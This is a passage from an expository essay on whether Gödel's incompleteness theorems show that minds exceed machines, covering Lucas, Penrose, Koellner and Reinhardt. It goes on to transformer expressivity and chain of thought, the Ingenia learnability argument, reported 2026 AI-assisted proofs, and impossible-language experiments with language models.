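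Gödel showed how to construct the missing sentence:

1. Give every formula a number. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 can have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way.
2. Treat proof-checking as arithmetic. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "x is the number of a proof in F of formula number y" is a relation between whole numbers, like "x is a multiple of y". F can express it and can check any particular case by calculation.
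3. Consider the following formula, which has a variable n: "Take formula number n and write the number n in place of its variable. No number is the number of a proof in F of the result." This formula has a number of its own, say g.
4. Write g in place of n. The outcome is a sentence, G, about what happens when someone takes formula number g and writes g in place of its variable. But what happens is that they get G. So G is true exactly if F does not prove G.

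If F proved G, that proof would have a number. F could prove by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G, and so would also prove the negation of G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, which means G is true. F doesn't disprove G either, as long as it never wrongly proves that a number with some checkable property exists. Rosser removed this condition by using a different sentence.

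F can itself prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A stronger system can sometimes prove the consistency of a weaker one. Koellner describes an endless sequence of such systems, in which second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

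The counterpart of Gödel's theorem for machines is that no machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program stops. Suppose a system proved only truths and had a proof, for every program that runs forever, that the program does so. A machine could then determine whether any program stops by running it while listing the system's theorems, because eventually either the program would stop or the proof that it runs forever would appear. Since no machine can do this, every system that proves only truths lacks such a proof for at least one program that runs forever.

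In the retrospective *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but said that Gödel's gave him "something more". Gödel's theorem provides, for example, a specific sentence that a person can apparently see to be true.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Whatever it can produce as true therefore corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
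2. A machine that could do everything a mind can do would be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G that this machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. Since this applies to any machine, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

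Lucas allowed that machines might surpass people in nearly every respect and that G might be trivial to know, so he was not claiming that people are cleverer than machines. He made the same point in answer to Turing, who had considered the objection in 1950 and replied that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas thought he didn't need to outdo them all at once, because a mechanist, who holds that the mind works like a machine, has to find a single machine that equals the mind. It was therefore enough for Lucas to find a fault in each candidate.

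Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. They could also build in a rule that keeps adding each new Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that this rule is finite, so the machine that follows it corresponds to a formal system and still has a Gödel sentence.

### Do we know that the machine is consistent?

The weak step is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

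Koellner's example of a system whose consistency is hard to establish is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that it can be stated as "no whole number has property P", where a calculation can check P for any given number. If the hypothesis were false, some number would have the property, Peano arithmetic could verify this, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. If the hypothesis is true, all the system's axioms are true, so it is consistent. When Koellner was writing in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

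Lucas could say that an ideal mathematician would be able to find out whether *any* given system is consistent. Someone with that ability could settle every statement of the form "no whole number has property P", for any checkable property P. No machine can do that, so if Lucas starts by crediting people with this ability, he assumes what he set out to prove.

Lucas saw the difficulty, which the logician Hartley Rogers had also raised, and defended our right to assert our own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of a system's consistency inside that system, but not informal arguments from outside. Lucas added that we must assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible at all, and that we can resolve to remove any contradiction we find. That may justify some confidence in ourselves, but the person in Lucas's argument has to judge a machine's consistency, perhaps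 that of a machine with millions of lines of code. Confidence in their own consistency doesn't help unless they already know that the machine reasons as they do.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing gave another answer in a 1947 lecture. He argued that Gödel's theorem and similar results limit machines that never make mistakes, but not how intelligent a machine may be if it isn't expected to be infallible. Mathematicians publish false proofs and later correct them, and a machine could do the same. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G, so Lucas's argument would not apply to it.

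Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake. When we notice a contradiction, we withdraw something we said, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a good reply to the suggestion that we are thoroughly inconsistent. But Lucas also claimed that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, which is less convincing.

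Rogers had proposed a machine that provisionally adopts statements it has not proved, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that the machine must choose its new axioms either at random or by a rule, and that if it uses a rule, Gödel's method applies again. As he says in a note, the method works if a machine can list the added axioms. A machine can list everything that Rogers's machine ever adopts, but it may be unable to list only the statements that Rogers's machine never drops, because whether a statement is dropped depends on everything Rogers's machine does later.

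More general versions of Gödel's theorem cover this final set of beliefs if all the beliefs in it are true. But to use such a theorem against the machine, a person would have to know that its final beliefs are all true without being able to tell which beliefs those are.

### Machines that cannot identify themselves

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that we are machines but can't find out which. Lucas's argument requires the mechanist to specify a machine, but a person could be a machine that nobody could ever specify. Even if neuroscientists one day wrote down the right program, it might be impossible for anyone to prove that everything it produced was true.

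The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who had revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), tried to close this gap. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm", where "sound" means yielding only truths. They might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, calls this the natural position for an advocate of AI. If we knew both that we were sound and that a system F captured our reasoning, we would know that F was sound, which F itself cannot prove. The advocate of AI can avoid the contradiction by denying that we know which system captures our reasoning.

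Penrose's new argument in the 1994 book doesn't require anyone to know this. In outline, a mathematician reasons like this:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system that consists of F with the supposition added as an axiom. On the supposition, F′ is sound too.
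4. So, on the supposition, I can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ can prove whatever I can conclude from the supposition. It therefore proves its own Gödel sentence, which no sound system can do. The supposition is false, whatever F is.

The argument seems to require only that mathematicians know their own reasoning is sound. They no longer have to identify a program or check it for contradictions.

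This assumption can produce a contradiction even when no machines are involved. Consider the sentence "I cannot know this sentence with certainty". If I knew it, it would be true, because whatever I know is true, and so I would not know it. This proves that I cannot know the sentence, using only the principle that what I know is true. But if I know this principle with certainty, the proof lets me know the sentence with certainty too, which is a contradiction.

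Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that Penrose's new argument requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences about truth and provability. Koellner cites results by Gödel, John Myhill, Richard Montague and others showing that quite general principles about knowledge or provability become inconsistent when they apply to sentences of this sort. Peano arithmetic avoids the problem because its notion of proof is always proof in a particular system, but Penrose needs a less restricted notion. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. Stern does construct a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument, but finds that argument implausible.

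Penrose then looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate, and proposed one involving quantum mechanics and gravity. Such a process may exist, but Gödel's theorem gives us no reason to expect it.

### The ideal mathematician

A real mathematician proves finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a very simple machine can print any finite list. Lucas's claim that minds exceed computers would therefore be false if it were only about the theorems people actually prove. He and Penrose must mean an ideal mathematician, who has unlimited time and memory and makes no lasting mistakes. Penrose argues that errors don't matter here because mathematicians can correct them, and that only the remaining "unassailable" truths count.

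The appeal to an ideal mathematician resembles Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, but there is less to support it. Linguists can test a proposed grammar against speakers' judgments about sentences. Nobody has a comparable account of the rules an ideal mathematician would follow, or of how much better than real people they would be. If "ideal" means that the mathematician ends up believing only truths, the definition assumes a success that nobody has shown how people could achieve. A fair comparison would also give the computer unlimited memory and a correct program.

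In 1998, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argued that nobody had stated a plausible version of mechanism precisely enough for the incompleteness theorems to refute it. Koellner shares some of these doubts, but for the sake of argument he lets Lucas and Penrose assume an ideal mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic, most of which contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

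The logician Solomon Feferman makes a different criticism in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). He agrees that mathematicians find proofs through trial and error, insight and inspiration rather than by a mechanical search, but he also thinks that everyday mathematics can be written as proofs in a formal system. These views are compatible because how people find theorems is a separate question from which theorems they find, and Gödel's theorem concerns only the second question.

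### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the mind exceeds every machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that either the mind exceeds every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve by any proof, or both.

Let K be the set of arithmetical statements that an ideal mathematician can prove, and assume that all of them are true. Suppose some machine produces exactly the statements in K. Then its output is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it omits some true statement φ. It also omits the negation of φ, since that is false. Since the output is K, the ideal mathematician can neither prove nor disprove φ. Hence, if the ideal mathematician can prove or disprove every arithmetical statement, no machine can produce exactly K.

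Gödel thought that both possibilities counted against materialism. If the mind exceeds every machine, it seems to exceed the brain too, because the brain appears to be a machine with a finite number of parts. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, then mathematics is not just our invention, because, as he put it, a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This second argument is doubtful, because people invented chess without knowing whether White can always force a win.

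Gödel called the claim that at least one of the possibilities holds "a mathematically established fact". Koellner defends that description with a formal theory called EAT, which contains arithmetic, standard principles about truth, and four principles about an ideal mathematician. Under these four principles, the mathematician can prove the truths of elementary logic and draw conclusions from what she has proved. Everything she proves is true, and whenever she can prove something, she can prove that she can. The logician William Reinhardt showed that Gödel's claim is provable in EAT.

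Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out which forms of mechanism are compatible with it. In the table, F stands for what a particular machine can produce.

| Form of mechanism | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine F produces exactly K. | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mathematician knows that some machine or other produces exactly K. | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine F, and the ideal mathematician knows that F produces exactly K. | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

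The last two rows are easy to confuse. Everyone who buys a raffle ticket knows that some ticket will win, but not which one. In the same way, the ideal mathematician could know that she is a machine without knowing which machine she is. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose saw that nobody can know which machine they are, and wrongly inferred that nobody is a machine.

These results show that nobody can refute mechanism from the principles in EAT alone, which Koellner thinks include every assumption that the early versions of the argument make explicit. They do not show that people are machines, because a claim can be consistent with a theory and still be false. Rescuing the argument against mechanism requires a further principle, and Penrose's attempt to supply one ran into paradox.

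### What the proofs of 2026 change

Lucas's argument never depended on how well existing computers did mathematics. But it probably gained some of its appeal because for decades, unlike now, computers mostly did calculations while people had the ideas.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the problem of whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow must stay smooth. OpenAI's system proved that it need not, because a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time while its energy remains finite. The solution is a shrinking, stretching vortex in which very large terms in the equations of fluid motion almost cancel. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started work. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours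 to produce and check a version in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs.

The agents found the proof themselves, though people directed their search. People asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, moved agents over from other problems, and had software pass the most useful insights between groups. Quanta Magazine also reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had made their own announcement twelve hours earlier, about a related problem on fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work beforehand, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

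The human contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was larger. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People usually call that kind of suggestion mathematical insight. Anyone who still thinks that machines lack insight must mean something by the word that does not show in the proofs machines find.

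Lucas could accept all of this, because neither result involves a machine proving its own Gödel sentence. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore stays within a fixed formal system, while Gödel's theorem concerns what such a system cannot prove. Success at hard problems does not exempt a machine from the theorem either, since a consistent system that proves the Riemann hypothesis still cannot prove its own consistency.

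The people who checked the proof had to deal with this limit. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, a program could exploit the flaw to prove anything. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checks therefore used two programs formally proved never to accept a false proof. But that guarantee is "relative to set theory", so anyone who relies on it must also trust set theory. Human mathematicians also rely on another system, or on informal confidence in their axioms, when they prove that a system is consistent. A machine can move to a stronger system in the same way.

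The proof also shows that the system in Koellner's example, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, is consistent, because the hypothesis is true. A person can now do what Lucas described and conclude that the system's Gödel sentence is true, but only because of a proof that a machine helped to find and that nobody can read in full. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable. Lucas might answer that an ideal mathematician would have found and understood the proof unaided. That may be so, but Gödel's theorem does not rule out an ideal machine doing the same.

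## What brains and neural networks can compute and learn

Given unlimited time and memory, any two general-purpose computers can compute exactly the same functions. Real systems have limited time and memory, so even if two of them are both computers, they can differ in which problems they can solve in a fixed number of steps, or in what they can learn from a feasible amount of data. Limits like these could distinguish people from language models even if Gödel's theorem does not.

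*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts doubts about language models by the limit they rely on. Lucas's argument was about uncomputability. Other sceptics hold that a task is computable but would take far too long, that no method could learn it from data, or that a network of a given design cannot represent the solution. The rest allege a category error. Mathematicians have made the most progress on what such networks can represent.

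### A single pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers. Each layer updates the lists for all the tokens at once, mainly by an operation known as attention, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define roughly as follows. For each pair of tokens i and j, the layer calculates a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant j is to i. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

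αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The new list for token i depends on an average of the other tokens' lists, using these weights. Within a layer, each token's result can be computed without the others' results, so a transformer runs fast on chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that this speed limits what a transformer can compute. In a single pass, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the longest chain of gates between input and output must stay the same length. TC⁰ therefore contains the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a constant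 number of steps.

The usual proof replaces each operation in the transformer with a small circuit. Averaging many numbers requires MAJORITY gates, and the other operations are no harder. Each small circuit has constant depth and the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the combined circuit also has constant depth.

The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal allowed a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to count positions in a text. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit still holds at far greater precision than any practical computer would use. If the number of bits is fixed, transformers stay in a smaller class of circuits without MAJORITY gates. Provably, no family of circuits in that class can tell, for strings of every length, whether more than half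 of the bits are 1s.

### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 2. The ball moves from position 1 to 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 2. Anyone who reads the swaps in order needs to remember only one number, the ball's position, but has to update it after each swap.

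With two cups, the ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd, and a circuit in TC⁰ can count the swaps all at once. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for five cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that following five cups is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰ and is probably larger. If NC¹ is larger, no transformer can follow the cups through lists of swaps of every length in a single pass. But nobody has proved that it is larger. As Kolaitis and Sengupta mention, nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

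The limit is also about handling lists of every length, and real lists are short. Another way to follow the cups is to combine neighbouring swaps. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 has the same effect as a single rearrangement that sends 1 to 5, 3 to 1 and 5 to 3. Combining pairs reduces 1,024 swaps to 512 rearrangements, then to 256, and to a single one after ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every list. But if a round took two layers, Llama's 126 layers would be enough for 2⁶³ swaps, more than anyone could type. So the theorem doesn't explain why a present-day model would give wrong answers after fifty swaps. More likely, the model did not learn this procedure in training.

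Training often doesn't. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained transformers to work out the result of a series of rearrangements of five items. When the networks had to answer at once, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers.

### What written steps add

The task becomes easy if the network may write down the ball's position after each swap: 3, 5, 5, 2. Each new number depends only on the last number and the next swap, so the network can compute it in one pass. The written steps serve as the network's memory, and AI researchers call them a chain of thought.

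Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much this helps depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input.

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory (an amount that grows with log n) |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading of the input, such as following the cups |
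| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n |
| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The last row comes from other researchers, whose results Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. A transformer can imitate a Turing machine even though it has no tape. At each step it outputs a token recording what the machine has just written and which way the head has moved. The transformer adds up the moves to get the head's current position, then finds the last time the head was there. The symbol the machine wrote then is the one now on the tape at that position.

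Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching tokens. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues proved that transformers with ordinary attention, as in the formula above, can also imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum number of written steps that transformers with a simplified form of attention need for various standard problems. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu showed, without relying on an unproved conjecture about circuits, that written steps do help with some tasks.

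A model that reasons at length before it answers, as the best ones now do, is therefore not confined to TC⁰. But all these theorems concern what some choice of weights could do, and they do not guarantee that training will find those weights.

### People need paper too

Brains can also take only a limited number of steps in sequence when they answer quickly. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognises a face in half a second can have used only about a hundred such steps. But brains have an advantage over a single pass of a transformer because their connections run in loops. This lets a person keep the ball's position in mind and update it for as long as the swaps continue, without writing anything down. This difference in structure doesn't separate people from machines in general, because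 recurrent neural networks, an older design, also have loops.

Human memory is also finite. Most people can follow one ball, but few can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that people often need pen and paper to carry out an algorithm, and doubts that they can carry out every algorithm mentally. Turing defined computation by idealising a person with unlimited paper. The transformer's equivalent of paper is its context window, the large but limited amount of text it can take into account. Comparing a person who has paper with a transformer that must answer at once would be unfair in Firestone's sense. No proof so far shows that people can compute something transformers cannot when both have unlimited working space.

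### The Ingenia theorem

Even if suitable weights exist, there may be no practical way to find them. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that this is true of human-like intelligence. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with a human-like mind is possible. But they say they have proved that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

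They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each record pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person did in it. A source D supplies as many records as she asks for. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones that a human might display in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, at most K bits long, such that

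Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the score for choosing a behaviour at random. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, random choice scores 25%. The quantity ε(n) is the required improvement. It may be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, but only with a probability that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n:

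1. Consider another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which.
2. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
3. Suppose some fast method M could do AI-by-Learning. Give M the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K = k.
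4. Test the program that M produces on new pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it does better than chance, a good program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2. So M does not exist.

Step 2 comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding them is slow. Hirahara proved that a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast method for every problem in NP, if the methods may use random numbers. The theorem therefore assumes that some problems in NP have no fast method, even with random numbers, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

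Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in loose tests but fails in careful ones. They say the same about systems for a single broad ability such as language or reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

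### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy objects that the proof is about the wrong data. The problem description presents D as a source of human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any source from which a computer can draw samples quickly, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance come from arbitrary sources of this sort. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those pairs, and then we could conclude nothing from step 4. The proof does show that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program could follow, which computer scientists have had good reason to believe since the 1980s.

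Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label these pictures is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

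Networks succeed at such tasks because the data have structure and the networks suit it. The pixels in a photograph are not random, and the networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to favour patterns likely to appear anywhere in a picture. Human behaviour has structure too. A record of people playing chess, for example, will contain almost no illegal moves. A learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, can make a search feasible that would be hopeless if every pattern were equally likely.

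Children are perhaps the clearest counterexample. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child is a computing system that learns to behave like a human, partly from examples and in a reasonable time. The theorem is supposed to cover every possible method, so it should apply to children even if evolution gave them a head start.

Guerzhoy considers the reply, attributed to van Rooij, that D is not completely arbitrary because the proof covers only sources that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy finds this insufficient, since many such sources have nothing to do with people. Showing that some part of human behaviour is hard to learn might also repair the proof. People can follow complicated algorithms, and someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key produces output that no machine could learn to predict. But no human could learn to predict it either,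 so this is a poor test of human-like intelligence. An algorithm may also become much easier to learn if the records include the intermediate steps that people write on paper.

Hirahara's paper suggests a further limitation, which concerns the length of the program. When a good program exists in the hard cases, it follows a very simple rule, such as whether the number of 1s among certain bits of x is odd or even. Ordinary algebra finds such a rule quickly, but it is hard to find out whether the rule also fits into an unusually short program. Listing which bits matter takes about n bits, so the proof needs K to be smaller than that, and Dr. Ingenia could solve these cases by buying more memory. AI developers have plenty of memory. A situation described in a million characters takes about eight million bits, while Llama's weights take up trillions. Van Rooij and colleagues could rely on cryptography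 instead, since Hirahara mentions that cryptographic assumptions make some patterns hard to learn even without a tight limit on the program's length. They would still have to show that human behaviour contains such patterns.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence is feasible. The Ingenia theorem leaves that question open.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

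In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in NP. The task is to find out whether some choice of true or false values for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables, such as "a or b or not c". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, that OpenAI had announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Aaronson gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). A computer has checked a version of the proof in Lean, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed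 refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result.

The Ingenia theorem does not depend on this hypothesis. Hirahara's result assumes only that some problems in NP have no fast randomised solution, and the new algorithm is still far from fast. Its running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ, but much faster than any fixed power of n. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, likewise notes that refuting the hypothesis would not establish that P equals NP. Szeider calculates that, in practice, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

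The refutation does remove one way to quantify the difficulty of an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. Hirahara's result alone does not establish this, because it rules out only running times that grow as a fixed power of n. One could once have combined it with the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get a figure for the minimum time required. A slightly weaker hypothesis, such as that 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power n^0.9 steps, would serve nearly as well, and the new algorithm does not contradict it. Still, many experts believed the original hypothesis, so its failure is a reason for somewhat less confidence in other unproved conjectures, including the one that puts the five cups outside TC⁰.

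### Languages that people cannot learn

Unlike most critics of language models, Chomsky complains that they learn too much. In his view, children learn languages quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages they can acquire. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) quotes his claim that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If he is right, models can learn languages that people cannot.

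Children learn language from far less data than large language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Llama-3.1-405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. A universal grammar could explain part of this gap by limiting the possibilities a child has to consider, since a learner with fewer possibilities needs fewer examples.

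The rules of real languages depend on phrases, not on counting words. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause to the front, wherever it comes in the sentence. No known language has a rule such as "put *not* after the third word", and linguists call a language with such rules impossible. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) cites brain-imaging studies by Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and others in which possible and impossible languages engaged different regions.

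Chomsky's evidence about machines was a 2020 study of recurrent networks by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. Julie Kallini and colleagues carried out the first large test with transformers in 2024. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on ordinary English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the words, at random or by a fixed rule, and others reversed their order. In the versions closest to the linguists' examples, a marker for the verb's ending came a fixed number of words after the verb. The researchers compared learning by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 small learned ordinary English better than the altered versions, which Kallini and colleagues took as evidence against Chomsky.

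However, some of the altered texts are harder for any learner. A sentence of ten different words can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling it at random adds up to log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 22 bits of uncertainty, or about 2.2 bits per word, which no learner could predict. This can multiply the perplexity by 2^2.2, or about 4.6. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* raises this kind of objection in its review of the experiments, concluding that models often learn real and impossible languages equally well, and that the impossible languages that are harder for them to learn are simply more complex or random.

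Reversed text is a fairer test because reversing a text loses no information. An ideal predictor would do equally well in both directions, so any difference must come from the learner. The same is true of shuffles that follow a fixed rule that can be undone. Tim Hunter raised a different problem in 2025. He pointed out that Kallini and colleagues never tested Chomsky's central contrast, between rules that count words and rules that depend on phrases. In their control version, the marker stands next to the verb, which a learner can master without any notion of a phrase.

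Later studies went beyond English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) trained GPT-2 small on languages from several families. The model usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, but it did not learn all real languages better than all impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* is more negative on both comparisons. It measured the lowest perplexity that a model reached and how fast the perplexity fell, and found similar results for each language and its impossible variants, with the model often doing better on the impossible variant.

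The second question in *Anything Goes?* sets a high standard, because perplexity also depends on a language's vocabulary, its spelling and how software divides it into tokens. One real language can therefore look harder than an altered version of another for reasons unrelated to universal grammar. But Chomsky's claim about people is also very strong. If children can't acquire impossible languages at all, a model that learned as they do should show a clear gap between possible and impossible languages, not just a slight preference for English over altered English.

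*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticises both sides. Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible, but the paper calls this ranking arbitrary because it isn't based on a count of the rules each language breaks. The paper also calls one reading of Chomsky's claim trivial. Models can learn to use "impossible concepts" if the training text contains them, but people can also invent and learn words for such things.

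*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) tests models on languages whose rules depend on fixed positions in the sentence, which are closer to the linguists' examples than random shuffles are. Like Kallini and colleagues, it finds that models learn impossible languages less efficiently. Together, the studies count against Chomsky's claim that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", at least for some networks and some languages. They don't show that the networks share the human restriction, because the differences are small and vary with the language and the measure.

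The human half of the comparison is also uncertain. Nobody has raised a child in an impossible language, so the claim that a child could not acquire one rests on brain scans of adults and on the absence of such languages from the world. Other things could explain that absence, such as the memory limits that make nested clauses hard to follow.

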